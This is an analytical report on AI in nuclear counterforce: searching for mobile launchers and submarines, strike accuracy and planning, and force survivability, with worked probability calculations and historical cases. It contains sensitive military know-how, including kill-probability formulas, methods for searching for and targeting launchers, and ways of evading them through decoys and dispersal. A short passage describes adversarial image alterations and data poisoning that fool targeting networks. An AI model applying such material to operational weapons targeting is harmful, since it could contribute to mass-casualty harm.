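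Drones can stay over an area for hours and record video, so they are well suited to tracking a single vehicle, but they have to reach the area first. Long and Green (2015) argue in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* that the RQ-170, a stealthy American drone that became publicly known in 2009, could follow launchers in countries with limited air defences, such as North Korea. RQ-170s flew over Iran undetected, though one crashed there in 2011. Russia and China have much stronger air defences, and Long and Green suggest only that careful routes might avoid the densest parts.

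Intercepted radio signals can reveal a launcher that no camera can see. If several receivers pick up the same transmission, a computer can compare their readings to estimate where it came from. Long and Green cite reports that a US Navy satellite system can narrow the position to an area several kilometres across. The content of the message may be more useful, because a crew that reports reaching a numbered site gives away its exact location if analysts already know where that site is. A large launcher usually travels with command, fuel and security vehicles, whose crews may also need to talk to one another. An attacker would get none of this information if the crews kept radio silence or used a landline.

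Sensors on the ground come closest to solving the identification problem. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* (Press, 2023) notes that they can use vibration, sound and radiation to identify vehicles near important sites, and sometimes their cargo. But someone has to plant them, and they can only monitor vehicles that pass close by.

### How software narrows the search

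No team of analysts could examine all these data by eye. One way to reduce the work is change detection, in which a program aligns a new image with an older one of the same place, corrects for differences in angle and lighting, and marks what is new. Fresh tyre tracks, an open garage or a new shape in a clearing could each trigger an alert. The program can ignore a long shed that resembles a launcher because the shed appears in both images, but lorries are harder to rule out because they move too.

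An alert from one sensor can direct another. For example, a radar satellite scanning a wide area might flag a clearing, and the software would have a drone or a higher-resolution satellite look at it. Bracken expects AI to be necessary for aiming such a network and thinks no single type of sensor will be enough.

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and AI software, describes a method for monitoring known air-defence missile sites in satellite images. The software uses the points an analyst marked on an earlier image of a site to help it find the equipment in a new one. This works well when the equipment stays in roughly the same place, but a mobile launcher would move in a crisis.

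### Why confirmation becomes the bottleneck

This example does not describe any real system. Suppose an attacker is looking for 50 launchers in an area of 100,000 square kilometres, about the size of South Korea. Software cuts the images into 10 million tiles, each 100 metres square. It detects 90 percent of the launchers and makes one false detection per 10,000 tiles.

| Search | Launchers found | False finds | Share of finds that are real |
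|---|---|---|---|
| One false detection per 10,000 tiles | 45 | 1,000 | 4% |
| One false detection per 100,000 tiles | 45 | 100 | 31% |
| One per 10,000, then a second check that keeps 90% of launchers and rejects 99% of false finds | 41 | 10 | 80% |

The problem, as with missile warning, is the low base rate. Launchers are so rare that a program that labeled every tile empty would be right 99.9995 percent of the time. According to Loss, this imbalance can teach a model to report almost nothing, because doing so scores well. A claim that a program is "99 percent accurate" is therefore almost meaningless without the number of false detections per tile.

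Fetter and Sankaran calculate that a program which mistook other vehicles for launchers only 0.01 percent of the time could produce about 100 false targets for every real one, compared with about 22 in the table at the same error rate. Their figure is higher because the software has more things it could mistake for a launcher. Their ratio implies about a million other vehicles for each launcher, while the example has 200,000 tiles for each.

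An analyst could reject many of the 1,000 false finds within seconds by looking at the image that triggered the alert. Vehicles that do resemble launchers would need another look from a different angle or sensor. If there were 200 of them and each check took a drone five minutes, one drone would need almost 17 hours, and ten would need about an hour and 40 minutes. Even in the shorter time, a launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour could travel more than 65 kilometres. Faster detection software would not reduce the time these checks take, and more sensitive software might flag more vehicles to check.

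An attacker who skipped the check would have to attack 1,045 places to hit 45 launchers, and the five that the software missed would survive. But checking also removes some real launchers from the list. After the second check, shown in the last row of the table, the list has far fewer false targets but is missing nine of the 50 launchers. To disarm an opponent, an attacker needs a list with few false targets and almost no missing launchers, and measures that improve one tend to worsen the other.

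### What earlier hunts achieved

In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia from mobile launchers. The American-led coalition carried out about 1,500 air strikes against the launchers over 43 days. Aircrews reported destroying about 80, and special forces claimed about 20 more. The official Gulf War Air Power Survey, which Loss quotes, could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any. The crews detected plenty of objects but could not identify them, and most, if not all, of what they hit seems to have been decoys, tanker lorries and other things that looked like launchers on infrared and radar sensors.

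US forces prepared far more thoroughly for a second Scud hunt in 2003. Fifteen intelligence agencies and military commands worked together to map likely launch areas, roads and hiding places. No Scuds appeared, so the war never tested the new methods.

Long and Green consider the 1991 hunt for Iraqi Scud missiles a misleading guide to finding and destroying nuclear launchers. The coalition had done almost nothing beforehand to learn where the Scuds would hide. Iraqi crews communicated by landline and courier, which left few radio signals to intercept. A Scud weighs less than half as much as the SS-25, a Soviet intercontinental missile that only certain roads could support. Pilots were reluctant to take risks to destroy inaccurate conventional missiles. They also had to use conventional bombs, which must land closer to a launcher than a nuclear warhead would.

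Long and Green's point about preparation is persuasive, because the United States has had decades to study North Korean and Chinese bases. Their point about radio is weaker, since a nuclear force could also rely on landlines. They reply that this would restrict the launchers' movements and slow retaliation, but a country afraid of losing its whole force might accept both. A nuclear warhead can compensate for an imprecise location, but not for mistaking a tanker lorry for a launcher.

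Some evidence from the Cold War suggests that tracking can work. After the Soviet Union deployed the SS-25, a mobile missile, in 1985, the Reagan administration ordered an urgent programme for attacking mobile missiles. The goal, according to an official history of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, was to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75 percent of the force. The United States listened to the missile units' communications and mapped where they deployed. It also worked on a stealthy drone to follow launchers from inside Soviet airspace, but cancelled it after the Cold War ended.

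It is hard to judge how well this worked. Censors blacked out the two pages of the official history that describe the agency's contribution. A Russian officer wrote that American satellites had located rail-mobile missiles by intercepting their radio signals, but he was citing Western press reports. Long and Green themselves call the evidence suggestive. It gives good reason to doubt many scholars' assumption that mobile missiles were untraceable, but it does not show that the United States could have found nearly all of them at once. An opponent that lost 75 percent of its launchers could still have retaliated with the remaining quarter.

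Most of the known Cold War effort to find missile launchers relied on intercepted signals and years of mapping. AI may therefore help more by finding patterns in a unit's habits over time than by recognising a launcher in a single photograph. But Bracken notes that no country has ever fully dispersed its mobile missiles from their peacetime locations. A model could therefore learn a unit's exercises in detail but have no examples of how the unit would behave before a war.

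### Published tests of machine search

The clearest published success is nearly a decade old and involved air-defence sites. In *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites* (2017), Marcum, Davis and colleagues trained neural networks on fewer than 100 examples of Chinese sites. One network reached 98.2 percent average accuracy on the Chinese site data, and they used it to search about 19.6 million image tiles from south-eastern China. It flagged about 9,300 tiles, which a second program grouped into about 2,100 candidate sites.

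Four people with no experience of analysing satellite images then checked the candidates. Marcum and colleagues report that this took an average of 42 minutes, about 81 times faster than searching an equal area by eye. The area was about 88,640 square kilometres, close to the size of the area in the illustrative search. The results were almost as accurate as the slower search, with an F1 score of about 90 percent. This score combines the share of real sites the searchers found with the share of their finds that were real.

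The novices spent little more than a second on each candidate. They could work so quickly because an air-defence site is a large, fixed installation, often with a distinctive layout of roads and launch pads, that they could recognise from the image alone. A single launcher in a forest has no such layout and may have left since the satellite took the picture. The study shows that AI can remove most of the work of searching for fixed sites, but it did not test whether AI can track mobile launchers.

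A later Air Force experiment shows that such performance can be fragile. Fetter and Sankaran describe a program trained to recognise a single surface-to-surface missile viewed at an angle. Testers gave it data from a sensor looking almost straight down at several missiles. The program was right only about 25 percent of the time but reported a 90 percent success rate, so users could not have detected the failure from its confidence score.

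An opponent could cause such failures deliberately. Researchers have altered images in ways that people can barely see but that cause a neural network to mislabel them. The same alterations often cause errors in other networks, so an opponent might not need a copy of the network it was targeting. Fetter and Sankaran cite a 2020 paper in which researchers defeated 13 proposed defences against such alterations. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) write in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that an opponent might also corrupt the training data.

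Press acknowledges that early algorithms were easy to fool, but expects hiding to become harder as developers train better models on more data. He is probably right about ordinary conditions, but a war might be different. Fetter and Sankaran point out that an opponent may not practise with all its countermeasures in peacetime. The attacker would then first discover some of them during the attack, with no time to retrain the software.

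### Classified programmes and Maven

The most relevant tests are probably secret. In June 2018, Reuters reported that the United States had several classified programmes exploring how AI could help protect against a nuclear strike. Their aims included searching satellite images and other data for signs that a country was preparing to launch a missile, and tracking and targeting mobile launchers in North Korea and elsewhere. Reuters relied on more than half a dozen anonymous sources, including US officials. Its article shows that the Pentagon was interested and spending money, but there seems to be no public account of how well the programmes worked.

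More is known about conventional targeting. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video from Iraq and Syria. Its successor, the Maven Smart System, uses computer vision to help identify targets and combines information from many sources for commanders. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites earlier research in which the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, with Maven and about 20 people, performed about as well as a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

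The United States reportedly used Maven extensively in its 2026 war against Iran. According to Kahn and colleagues, Maven cut the time needed to get information to senior commanders from hours or days to minutes, and helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time.

These reports are good evidence that AI can speed up conventional targeting, but not that it can find nuclear launchers reliably, because they measure speed and the number of targets rather than the share the system missed or misidentified. A conventional campaign, unlike a disarming strike, can also continue if the first day's attacks miss some targets.

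### Could satellites watch every road?

The strongest case for continuous tracking comes from an analysis of North Korea by Press and Keir Lieber. As Loss summarises it, they estimated that 20 radar satellites could cover at least 90 percent of the country's roads on up to 50 passes a day. Eight drones, four of them inside North Korean airspace, could keep about 97 percent of the roads under constant surveillance. North Korea's small territory and weak air defences favour the attacker.

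Fifty evenly spaced passes would be about 29 minutes apart, and a launcher travelling at 40 kilometres an hour would cover about 19 kilometres in that time. The satellites could therefore map where launchers tended to go, but they would need help from drones or other sensors to follow a particular one. Loss also points out that the estimate covers only whether a sensor could see a launcher. It assumes that someone would recognise every launcher in the data, and that assumption is a problem for the search calculation.

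The satellites in this estimate use radar, which can see through cloud, so cloud would matter mainly if the attacker wanted a photograph to confirm what the radar had found. Terrain is a more serious problem, because radar satellites look down at an angle and a steep hillside can hide a road behind it. Even a small share of hidden road could matter a great deal, since launcher crews would presumably park there if they knew where it was.

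Launchers are even harder to find in tunnels. North Korea bases its launchers in underground facilities, where satellites cannot see them. An attacker could watch the entrances but would not know which launcher was inside or whether there was another way out. Decoys and disguises make launchers harder to identify when they come out. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile hidden in a vehicle that looked like an ordinary lorry, and Fetter and Sankaran think that even the sharpest satellite images could not have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of real ones.

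Each interruption also forces the attacker to identify the launcher again. If the attacker has a 95 percent chance of keeping track of a launcher through each hour, the chance of tracking it for 12 hours without losing it is 0.95^12, or about 54 percent. Software can search for a lost vehicle near where it disappeared, but if the launcher leaves a tunnel alongside similar vehicles, the software may follow the wrong one. Horowitz and colleagues think that machine learning could in principle help find and track launchers, but that the need for real-time information limits its usefulness for a disarming strike.

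Monitoring larger countries would take far more satellites. Fetter and Sankaran cite a 2007 Congressional Budget Office study of 21 powerful radar satellites. The satellites could have imaged a given area at 1-metre resolution only 20 to 40 percent of the time, and would have cost $66 billion to $95 billion to build and run for 20 years. Today's small radar satellites are far cheaper, but each can survey only about a hundredth as much ground. Hundreds or thousands of them could provide persistent coverage. A constellation that large no longer looks impossible, given that SpaceX had more than 5,800 Starlink communications satellites in orbit by April 2024.

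Fetter and Sankaran conclude that a capable, determined opponent should be able to counter such surveillance, while Press thinks the advantage is shifting towards those who search. Their views are closer than they seem, because the answer depends on the opponent. A country with few launchers and weak air defences, such as North Korea, has good reason to worry. The public evidence does not show that anyone can continuously track Russia's or China's whole mobile force.

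### Why submarines are a different problem

Seawater blocks radar and most light, so the satellites that search for launchers are of little use against a submerged submarine. A shallow, fast submarine raises waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which a satellite might detect if it were already pointed at the right place. A submarine moving slowly at a depth of 100 metres leaves no detectable waves.

Sound travels far underwater, and during the Cold War the US Navy laid microphones that could detect Soviet submarines across hundreds of miles of ocean. Early Soviet missile submarines had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to get within range of the United States, so the Navy could use the microphones to tell American submarines roughly where to meet and follow them. Long and Green describe this tracking as highly effective. It became harder in the 1970s, when the Soviet Union deployed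 longer-range missiles and its submarines could stay in protected waters near home.

AI may help separate a quiet submarine from the noise of the sea, but a sensor still has to be close enough to detect it. US missile submarines can patrol almost 300 million square kilometres of ocean. Fetter and Sankaran imagine a future magnetic sensor with a range of 5 kilometres, well beyond that of conventional ones. Scanning the whole area once a day with such sensors would take about 10,000 drones in constant flight, roughly the number of commercial aircraft in the air worldwide at any moment. The sensors would be more useful in a narrow strait, where a submarine has to pass close to them.

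## Can AI make nuclear strikes more accurate?

Nuclear missiles became far more accurate between the 1980s and the 2010s, mainly because engineers improved navigation, guidance and fuzing. There is little public evidence that AI has made them more accurate still. AI can probably help an attacker more by locating targets and revising plans quickly, which matters most against mobile launchers.

### Three meanings of accuracy

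The usual measure of a missile's accuracy is its circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the aim point within which half of its warheads are expected to land. If the CEP is 100 metres, about half the warheads should land within 100 metres of the aim point.

The aim point may be wrong. Target location error is the distance between where an attacker believes a target is and where it really is. This error may be only a few metres for a silo that satellites have photographed for years, but many kilometres for a launcher that has moved since it was last seen.

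A weapon can also land exactly where the attacker aimed it and destroy the wrong thing. In the earlier example of a search for 50 launchers, about a fifth of the objects left on the list after a second check were not launchers, so shots at those objects would be wasted even if every weapon hit its aim point.

### The chance of destroying one target

Suppose a warhead destroys its target whenever it explodes within a certain distance, called the lethal radius (LR). A textbook formula gives the chance that one warhead will succeed:

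1 − 0.5^((LR/CEP)²)

If the lethal radius equals the CEP, the chance of destroying the target is 50 percent by definition. Because the formula squares the ratio of lethal radius to CEP, a modest improvement in CEP can raise that chance substantially.

A lethal radius of 300 metres is reasonable for a large warhead and a strong silo. Scientific American (1983) gave roughly that distance for a half-megaton explosion and an American silo that could withstand 2,000 pounds per square inch of blast pressure. At that radius, a warhead with a CEP of 200 metres has a 79 percent chance of destroying the silo, and reducing the CEP to 100 metres raises the chance to 99.8 percent.

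Now suppose the attacker also has a target location error of 300 metres. If that error is random, independent of the missile's own error and measured in the same way as CEP, the two combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(100² + 300²) ≈ 316 metres

Using 316 metres instead of the CEP in the formula lowers the calculated chance of success from 99.8 percent to about 46 percent. The last two rows of the table show what the attacker would gain by halving each error.

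| CEP | Target location error | Chance of destroying the target |
|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 0 | 79% |
| 100 m | 0 | 99.8% |
| 100 m | 300 m | 46% |
| 50 m | 300 m | 49% |
| 100 m | 150 m | 85% |

Better guidance barely helps here, because the attacker would be aiming at the wrong place. Even a missile with no guidance error would have only a 50 percent chance of success.

The formula simplifies by assuming that the warhead always works, that the lethal radius is a sharp boundary and that misses scatter evenly around the aim point. If one missile in ten fails, a single missile's chance of success cannot exceed 90 percent, however small the CEP. Misses may also have a common cause. If an error in the guidance software made every missile of one type land 400 metres too far, a second warhead would probably miss as well.

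Leitenberg (1985), in *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, warned that calculations like these describe capability "on paper". They assume that targets stay still, and they leave out both the possibility that the opponent fires first and the complications of a massive simultaneous attack. The results also depend on how strong the opponent's silos are. A moderately accurate missile that threatens a silo built to withstand 300 pounds per square inch probably no longer threatens it if the opponent strengthens the silo to 2,000.

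Paper calculations have still influenced policy. In the late 1970s, many American politicians feared a "window of vulnerability" in which Soviet missiles could destroy most US silos. Some experts objected that a nuclear attack would be too uncertain for any such advantage to be usable, according to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008). Leitenberg also thought most published estimates greatly exaggerated American losses. But the fear helped clear the way for new US weapons, including the Trident II, an accurate submarine-launched missile.

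### Where the past gains came from

A ballistic missile does most of its steering in the first few minutes of flight. After the engines stop, the warhead coasts, and at intercontinental range an error of a tenth of a metre per second in its speed can move the point of impact by several hundred metres. Missiles launched from submarines could also miss because of errors in the submarine's estimate of its own position.

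Lieber and Press (2016), in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict*, argue that computers have caused a revolution in accuracy by improving guidance, surveillance and command systems. Their 2017 policy brief for the Belfer Center, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, gives a warhead from a US submarine about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance by 2017. They attribute the increase to better missile guidance and better knowledge of the submarine's position. If the lethal radius stayed the same, the standard kill-probability formula implies that the circular error probable (CEP) shrank to about a fifth of its earlier size.

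Their brief mentions AI separately, as one of several technologies that add to the effects of better accuracy and sensing. The rise from 9 to 90 percent is therefore not evidence of what machine learning can do for guidance.

Fuzing has also improved. A warhead on a slightly high path could once fly over a silo and explode too far beyond it. The US Navy has fitted many of its warheads with a fuze that can detonate them above the target instead. This makes a warhead more likely to destroy the silo without making the missile more accurate, so CEP alone understates the improvement.

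Lieber and Press conclude that a plausible strike could eliminate even 200 hardened silos. If each warhead had a 90 percent chance of destroying its target, one warhead per silo would leave about 20 silos intact on average. Two warheads per silo would leave about two, and the attacker would have only a 13 percent chance of destroying all 200. With three, that chance would rise to about 82 percent. These figures assume that every warhead succeeds or fails independently, which would not be true if the warheads shared a guidance error.

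Sending several warheads at one silo also used to be difficult because a warhead that missed could throw up a cloud of dust that shielded the silo from the next one, a problem known as fratricide. In 1985, Leitenberg counted it among the main constraints on counterforce. Lieber and Press say that better accuracy has essentially eliminated it. Their case that silos are vulnerable is strong overall, although nobody has tested a coordinated attack on this scale.

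### Could AI guide the weapon itself?

In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, a 2023 study for the US State Department, McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues suggest that AI could make a warhead more accurate by recognising its target near the end of flight. They do not present this as a test result.

Target recognition can help a weapon only if it has a sensor to view the target and a way to steer towards it. Cruise missiles and some guided bombs have both, but most ballistic missile warheads have neither, so AI could not correct their paths without a substantial redesign.

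Guiding a warhead by matching images to a map is older than modern machine learning. The Pershing II, a nuclear missile that the United States deployed in West Germany from 1983, compared radar images of the ground with a stored map as its warhead descended. A machine-learning model might do this better if snow, smoke or earlier explosions have changed the scene. It might also help a cruise missile stay on course when an enemy is jamming satellite navigation.

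Putting the model inside the weapon would be risky because nobody may be able to stop a missile that selects the wrong vehicle in its last seconds of flight, whereas an analyst can reject a false detection from a satellite. McDonnell and colleagues also warn that a missile using AI to steer around air defences might never reach its target if the enemy's wartime defences differed from those in the training data.

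### Why a moving launcher is a different problem

A launcher travelling at 40 kilometres an hour can be 20 kilometres away after 30 minutes, roughly the flight time of an ICBM. Since the attacker does not know which way it went, the launcher could be anywhere in a circle of about 1,260 square kilometres. Reducing a missile's CEP from 200 metres to 100 does not help if the target may be 20 kilometres from the aim point.

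This is the worst case for the attacker, because roads and hills limit where the launcher can go, and a parked launcher might still be there when the warhead arrives. But the attacker could not count on every crew staying put, particularly if the other side's early-warning system had detected the launch.

The area where a launcher could be grows with the square of the time since it was sighted. Suppose an attacker needs 10 minutes to confirm the sighting, choose a weapon and send the order, and the weapon takes another 30 minutes to arrive. After those 40 minutes, the launcher could be anywhere in about 2,230 square kilometres. If AI cut the first 10 minutes to one, the area would shrink by about 40 percent, to 1,340 square kilometres. Most of the uncertainty would remain because software cannot shorten the flight.

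Firing from closer range would help more. If a missile were launched one minute after the sighting and flew for 15 minutes, the launcher could be anywhere within an area of about 360 square kilometres when the missile arrived. A drone or aircraft already following the launcher could attack within a minute or two. The attacker could also send new coordinates to a weapon in flight, but only if the weapon could receive them and turn far enough to reach them.

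An attacker without fresh data on a launcher's location could try to destroy everything in the area where it might be. McDonnell and colleagues note that this could take many nuclear warheads. As an illustration, if one warhead could destroy a launcher anywhere within 3 kilometres, the attacker would need at least 45 to cover the 1,260 square kilometres around a single launcher's last position. Against 50 launchers in separate areas, it would need more than 2,000.

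McDonnell and colleagues think AI might make such barrages unnecessary by combining better surveillance with conventional missiles that recognise their targets. This may be the strongest argument for putting AI inside a weapon, since a missile that came within a kilometre or two of a launcher could find it and correct its course. Getting that close would still require a recent sighting of the launcher.

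Lieber and Press doubt that conventional weapons are good enough when the attacker has to destroy every target. The most powerful American conventional bomb explodes with the force of only 3 to 5 tons of TNT, while the smallest setting on a US nuclear bomb produces about 300 tons. The nuclear explosion has roughly 4.5 times the destructive radius, so the attacker can miss by more and still destroy the target. The extra radius matters less against a launcher than against a silo, because a conventional missile that hits a launcher will probably wreck it.

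American officials already struggled with this problem in the 1980s, when they called mobile missiles "relocatable targets". In a memo in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988*, one official complained that a long-term solution would be very expensive and that nobody had properly assessed it. He also noticed that US analysts rated Soviet mobile missiles very survivable but similar American ones not very survivable.

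### Turning new information into a strike plan

To attack a target that has moved, planners need its new location, but they also have to decide which weapon can reach it, when that weapon should arrive and whether the change will interfere with the rest of the attack. The Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment of the 1980s was an attempt to apply AI to this work. It was meant to turn reconnaissance data into nuclear targeting plans, according to Edward Geist, a RAND researcher quoted in *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018). Geist does not say how well it worked.

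Ordinary computing was speeding up military planning at about the same time. Berry (1989) reported that preparing a single mission folder by hand could take up to 96 hours for Strategic Air Command, which then ran the US bombers and land-based missiles. A new Air Force computer system could plan complex strike missions in minutes instead of days. Software without machine learning may therefore have achieved much of the possible time savings in planning decades ago.

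Newer planning methods aim to keep revising a plan as the situation changes. Saltini and colleagues contrast this "adaptive" planning with older methods that relied on fixed flight profiles and prepared logistics. They describe a system that merges satellite images and other intelligence into a database of targets, ranks the targets by threat and importance, and recommends changes. AI might also prepare the technical details of a strike, but targeting officers would review and approve any change before it took effect. Because the real systems are classified, they inferred much of this from public documents, so their account is better evidence of where planning is heading than of what AI does today.

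Such a plan could be difficult to review because a change that looks sensible for one target can damage the whole attack. McDonnell and colleagues imagine a planner who asks an AI system to maximise the chance of destroying a particular target. The system might choose weapons that do so but raise dust and fallout that stop other warheads from destroying nearby targets. The planner would need to see the effect on the entire plan, and the system would need instructions to account for it.

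Nuclear plans were hard for outsiders to understand long before anyone proposed using AI to revise them. The Nautilus Institute's *U.S. Strategic Command Force Structure Studies* (2001) observed that very few people in the White House or Congress had ever read the main US war plan. Even fewer understood how planners turned a president's guidance into a list of strikes. AI that revised the list every few minutes could make the plan even harder to understand, unless it explained each change in terms a president could check.

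After a strike, planners have to work out what it destroyed. Saltini and colleagues suggest that AI could help by analysing satellite images and readings from sensors that detect explosions. Knowing which targets survived could save many warheads. If an attacker fired one warhead at each of 100 silos with a 79 percent chance of success, about 21 silos would survive on average. With perfect damage assessment, the attacker could fire again at only those 21 silos instead of all 100. But by then the opponent might have launched the remaining missiles, and smoke and dust could hide the damage.

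Damage assessment is even harder with mobile launchers. A crater on top of a silo is good evidence that the silo was destroyed, but a launcher may never have been on the forest road that was hit. Pilots who hunted Scuds in 1991 believed they had destroyed dozens of launchers, though no one could later confirm this.

### Would more accurate weapons kill fewer people?

A more accurate weapon can destroy the same target with a smaller explosion. Lieber and Press use the rule of thumb that destructive radius grows with the cube root of explosive power, or yield, so an explosion eight times as powerful has twice the radius. An attacker that halves its CEP can therefore use one-eighth of the yield and keep the same chance of success. In the worked example, a 500-kiloton warhead with a CEP of 200 metres has a 79 percent chance of destroying the silo, as does a warhead of about 63 kilotons with a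 CEP of 100 metres.

Lower yields also make it easier to limit fallout. Most local fallout comes from soil and debris that the fireball draws up, so an explosion high enough to keep the fireball off the ground produces much less. Lieber and Press argue that accurate, low-yield weapons exploding in the air could destroy hardened nuclear sites with virtually no fallout and far fewer deaths. McDonnell and colleagues suggest that AI models of weapon effects could give planners the confidence to choose lower yields and detonate weapons higher above the ground.

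That confidence might be misplaced. No country has exploded a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere since 1980, so a model would have to learn mostly from old test data and simulations. If it recommended too low a yield, the target would survive. A lower yield also leaves less room for errors in locating the target. With a CEP of 100 metres and a target location error of 300 metres, the 500-kiloton warhead has a 46 percent chance of success, compared with about 14 percent for the 63-kiloton warhead.

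Mobile launchers are easier to damage than silos, so even a small nuclear weapon can destroy them from a greater distance than it could a silo. Lieber and Press think that a low-yield explosion in the air could still destroy a launcher that has moved between the sighting and the weapon's arrival. This is plausible for a delay of a minute or two, but a launcher might travel 20 kilometres during an ICBM's flight, which would put it out of a small weapon's range of damage.

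The main objection to low-yield weapons is that leaders might be more willing to use them. McDonnell and colleagues warn that reducing fallout and civilian deaths could make nuclear weapons "more usable from the leader's perspective" and so increase the risk of escalation. Supporters partly intend to make the weapons more usable, because an opponent may not believe that a president would kill millions of people in response to a limited nuclear attack, but might believe a threat to destroy its remaining weapons with few civilian deaths. Lieber and Press want the United States to have such an option in case an opponent that is losing a conventional war turns to nuclear weapons.

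Both sides can accept that a smaller explosion kills fewer people than a larger one in the same place. They disagree about whether leaders would use nuclear weapons more often if each use seemed less terrible, and calculating blast or fallout cannot resolve that disagreement.

The estimates of deaths also depend on whether the opponent retaliates. A low-yield strike might kill few civilians near the silos, but a single surviving missile could kill hundreds of thousands of people if the opponent fired it at a city. Planning software could therefore dangerously mislead a president by giving a casualty estimate that covered only the first strike, even if that estimate were correct.

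## Can AI help nuclear forces survive an attack?

The tools that help an attacker find launchers can also help a country protect its own. McDonnell and colleagues list survivability among the four areas where AI could reduce nuclear risk. But even if a launcher survives, retaliation can succeed only if the crew receives an order to fire, the missile works, and the warhead gets past any defences around its target.

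### Survival as a chain

The chance that a missile delivers its warhead in retaliation is the product of four chances, each of which assumes that the earlier steps succeeded:

survives the attack × receives the order × works as designed × gets past missile defences

Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers, each carrying one missile with one warhead. An attacking warhead aimed at a launcher has a 90 percent chance of destroying it. Each surviving missile has a 90 percent chance of receiving the launch order, a 90 percent chance of working and an 80 percent chance of getting past defences. About 65 percent of the surviving missiles would therefore deliver their warheads.

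If the attacker finds 90 launchers and fires one warhead at each, it destroys 81. If it finds only 50, it destroys 45. The country could also add four convincing decoys per launcher. If the attacker then finds all 500 objects but cannot tell which are real, and it has 200 warheads, it targets 40 real launchers on average and destroys 36.

| Attack on 100 launchers | Launchers that survive | Warheads delivered in retaliation |
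|---|---|---|
| Attacker finds 90% | 19 | 12 |
| Attacker finds 50% | 55 | 36 |
| Attacker finds everything, but faces 400 decoys | 64 | 41 |

Without the decoys, the attacker could have destroyed all but about one of the launchers by firing two warheads at each. The decoys mean it would need 450 warheads to reduce the number of surviving launchers to 19.

These averages can hide the risk of total failure. If each missile separately has a 10 percent chance of missing the order, the retaliation shrinks by about a tenth. If the whole network has a 10 percent chance of failing at once, the average is the same, but there is a 10 percent chance of no retaliation.

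AI could affect every part of the chain. The next table shows how far each use has progressed, based on public evidence. "Fielded" means in service, and "tested" means someone has tried the technique on the relevant task.

| Step | What AI could do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Survive | Speed up warning so that forces can disperse | Fielded, with AI's contribution unknown |
| Survive | Make movements harder to predict | Proposed |
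| Survive | Check a country's own forces for visible signs | Proposed |
| Survive | Create and coordinate decoys | Proposed |
| Receive the order | Reroute messages around damage | Proposed for NC3 |
| Receive the order | Defend networks against cyberattack | Proposed for NC3, in development for other networks |
| Work | Predict equipment failures | Proposed for nuclear forces |
| Get past defences | Tell warheads from decoys | Tested, but helps the side defending against missiles |

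### Using warning to disperse

A mobile launcher is easiest to destroy in its garrison, because the attacker knows where that is. If launchers that travel at 40 kilometres an hour leave 10 minutes before the warheads arrive, each could be anywhere within an area of about 140 square kilometres. If faster software gave the crews three more minutes, the area would grow to about 236 square kilometres. An attacker whose warheads destroy launchers within 3 kilometres would need at least nine warheads to cover the larger area, instead of at least five.

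Roads and hills reduce these numbers. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that an attacker would need several to a dozen warheads for each launcher confined to a single road. If the launcher could use several roads or drive off-road after a warning, the attacker would need at least several dozen.

A few extra minutes of warning help bombers even more. If bombers can take off 15 seconds apart, three extra minutes would let 12 more leave each runway. This assumes the crews are already on board with the engines running, which warning software cannot ensure.

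Dispersal is also a much safer response to a doubtful warning than launching missiles. Bomber crews started their engines during the false alarm of June 1980 and then shut them down, but nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch. Software that raises too many false alarms to justify a launch might therefore still be good enough to justify moving forces. But preparing to move can tempt an opponent to attack first, as with the North Korean launchers that Chambers and colleagues discussed.

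### Hiding launchers and multiplying targets

Crews' habits can reveal where dispersed launchers are hiding. Lin (2025), in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, cites experts who think AI could help an attacker understand the routines and doctrine behind launchers' movements. Suppose a launcher has ten hiding places but spends 40 percent of its time in one of them, and a warhead has a 90 percent chance of destroying a launcher at the place it is aimed at. A single warhead aimed at the most-used place would have a 36 percent chance of destroying the launcher. If the launcher spent equal time in all ten, the chance would fall to 9 percent.

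Choosing launcher locations at random takes only a random-number generator, but roads, bridges and fuel supplies limit where crews can go. Machine learning could help check whether the movements are still unpredictable. A country could train a model on its launchers' past movements, and if the model can predict the next one, an opponent's model might be able to as well.

Planning software could also schedule movements for times when satellites are least likely to detect them. Fetter and Sankaran used a year of hourly weather data to estimate when satellite cameras could have seen four American submarine and bomber bases. All four were visible at once less than 1 percent of the time. The software would also have to account for the orbits of radar satellites.

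A country can also search for its own launchers as an opponent would. Unlike the opponent, it knows where every launcher is, so it can count exactly how many its software misses and then try different camouflage nets, parking places or routes. These tests can give false reassurance, because a net that hides a launcher from a commercial satellite may not hide it from an opponent's secret sensor.

Many countermeasures do not need AI. Fetter and Sankaran list camouflage against cameras, jammers and radar-absorbing materials against radar, and short radio bursts or landlines against eavesdropping. They think generative AI could help produce fake radio traffic that an opponent would struggle to tell from real traffic. A country could deploy hundreds of decoy transmitters for each real one fairly cheaply.

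Horowitz and colleagues raise the more radical possibility that states might use uncrewed nuclear-armed vehicles to make a second strike more secure. Such vehicles would improve a country's ability to retaliate, but they would also make it harder to ensure that nuclear weapons are never used without authority, because someone could hack a vehicle or its operators could lose control of it.

### Does AI favour the finder or the hider?

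In 1996, the head of the US Air Force predicted that it would become possible in the first quarter of this century to track and target "anything that moves on the surface of the earth". That period is over, and there is no public evidence that any country can do this. RAND researcher Edward Geist argues in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, which Lin reviews, that more computing power will not change that.

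Sensors break, analysts make mistakes and enemies plant false information. Geist argues that to decide which reports to ignore, a computer needs a theory of how they might be wrong, which it cannot get from the reports alone. More data will not help if the same deception affects all of it.

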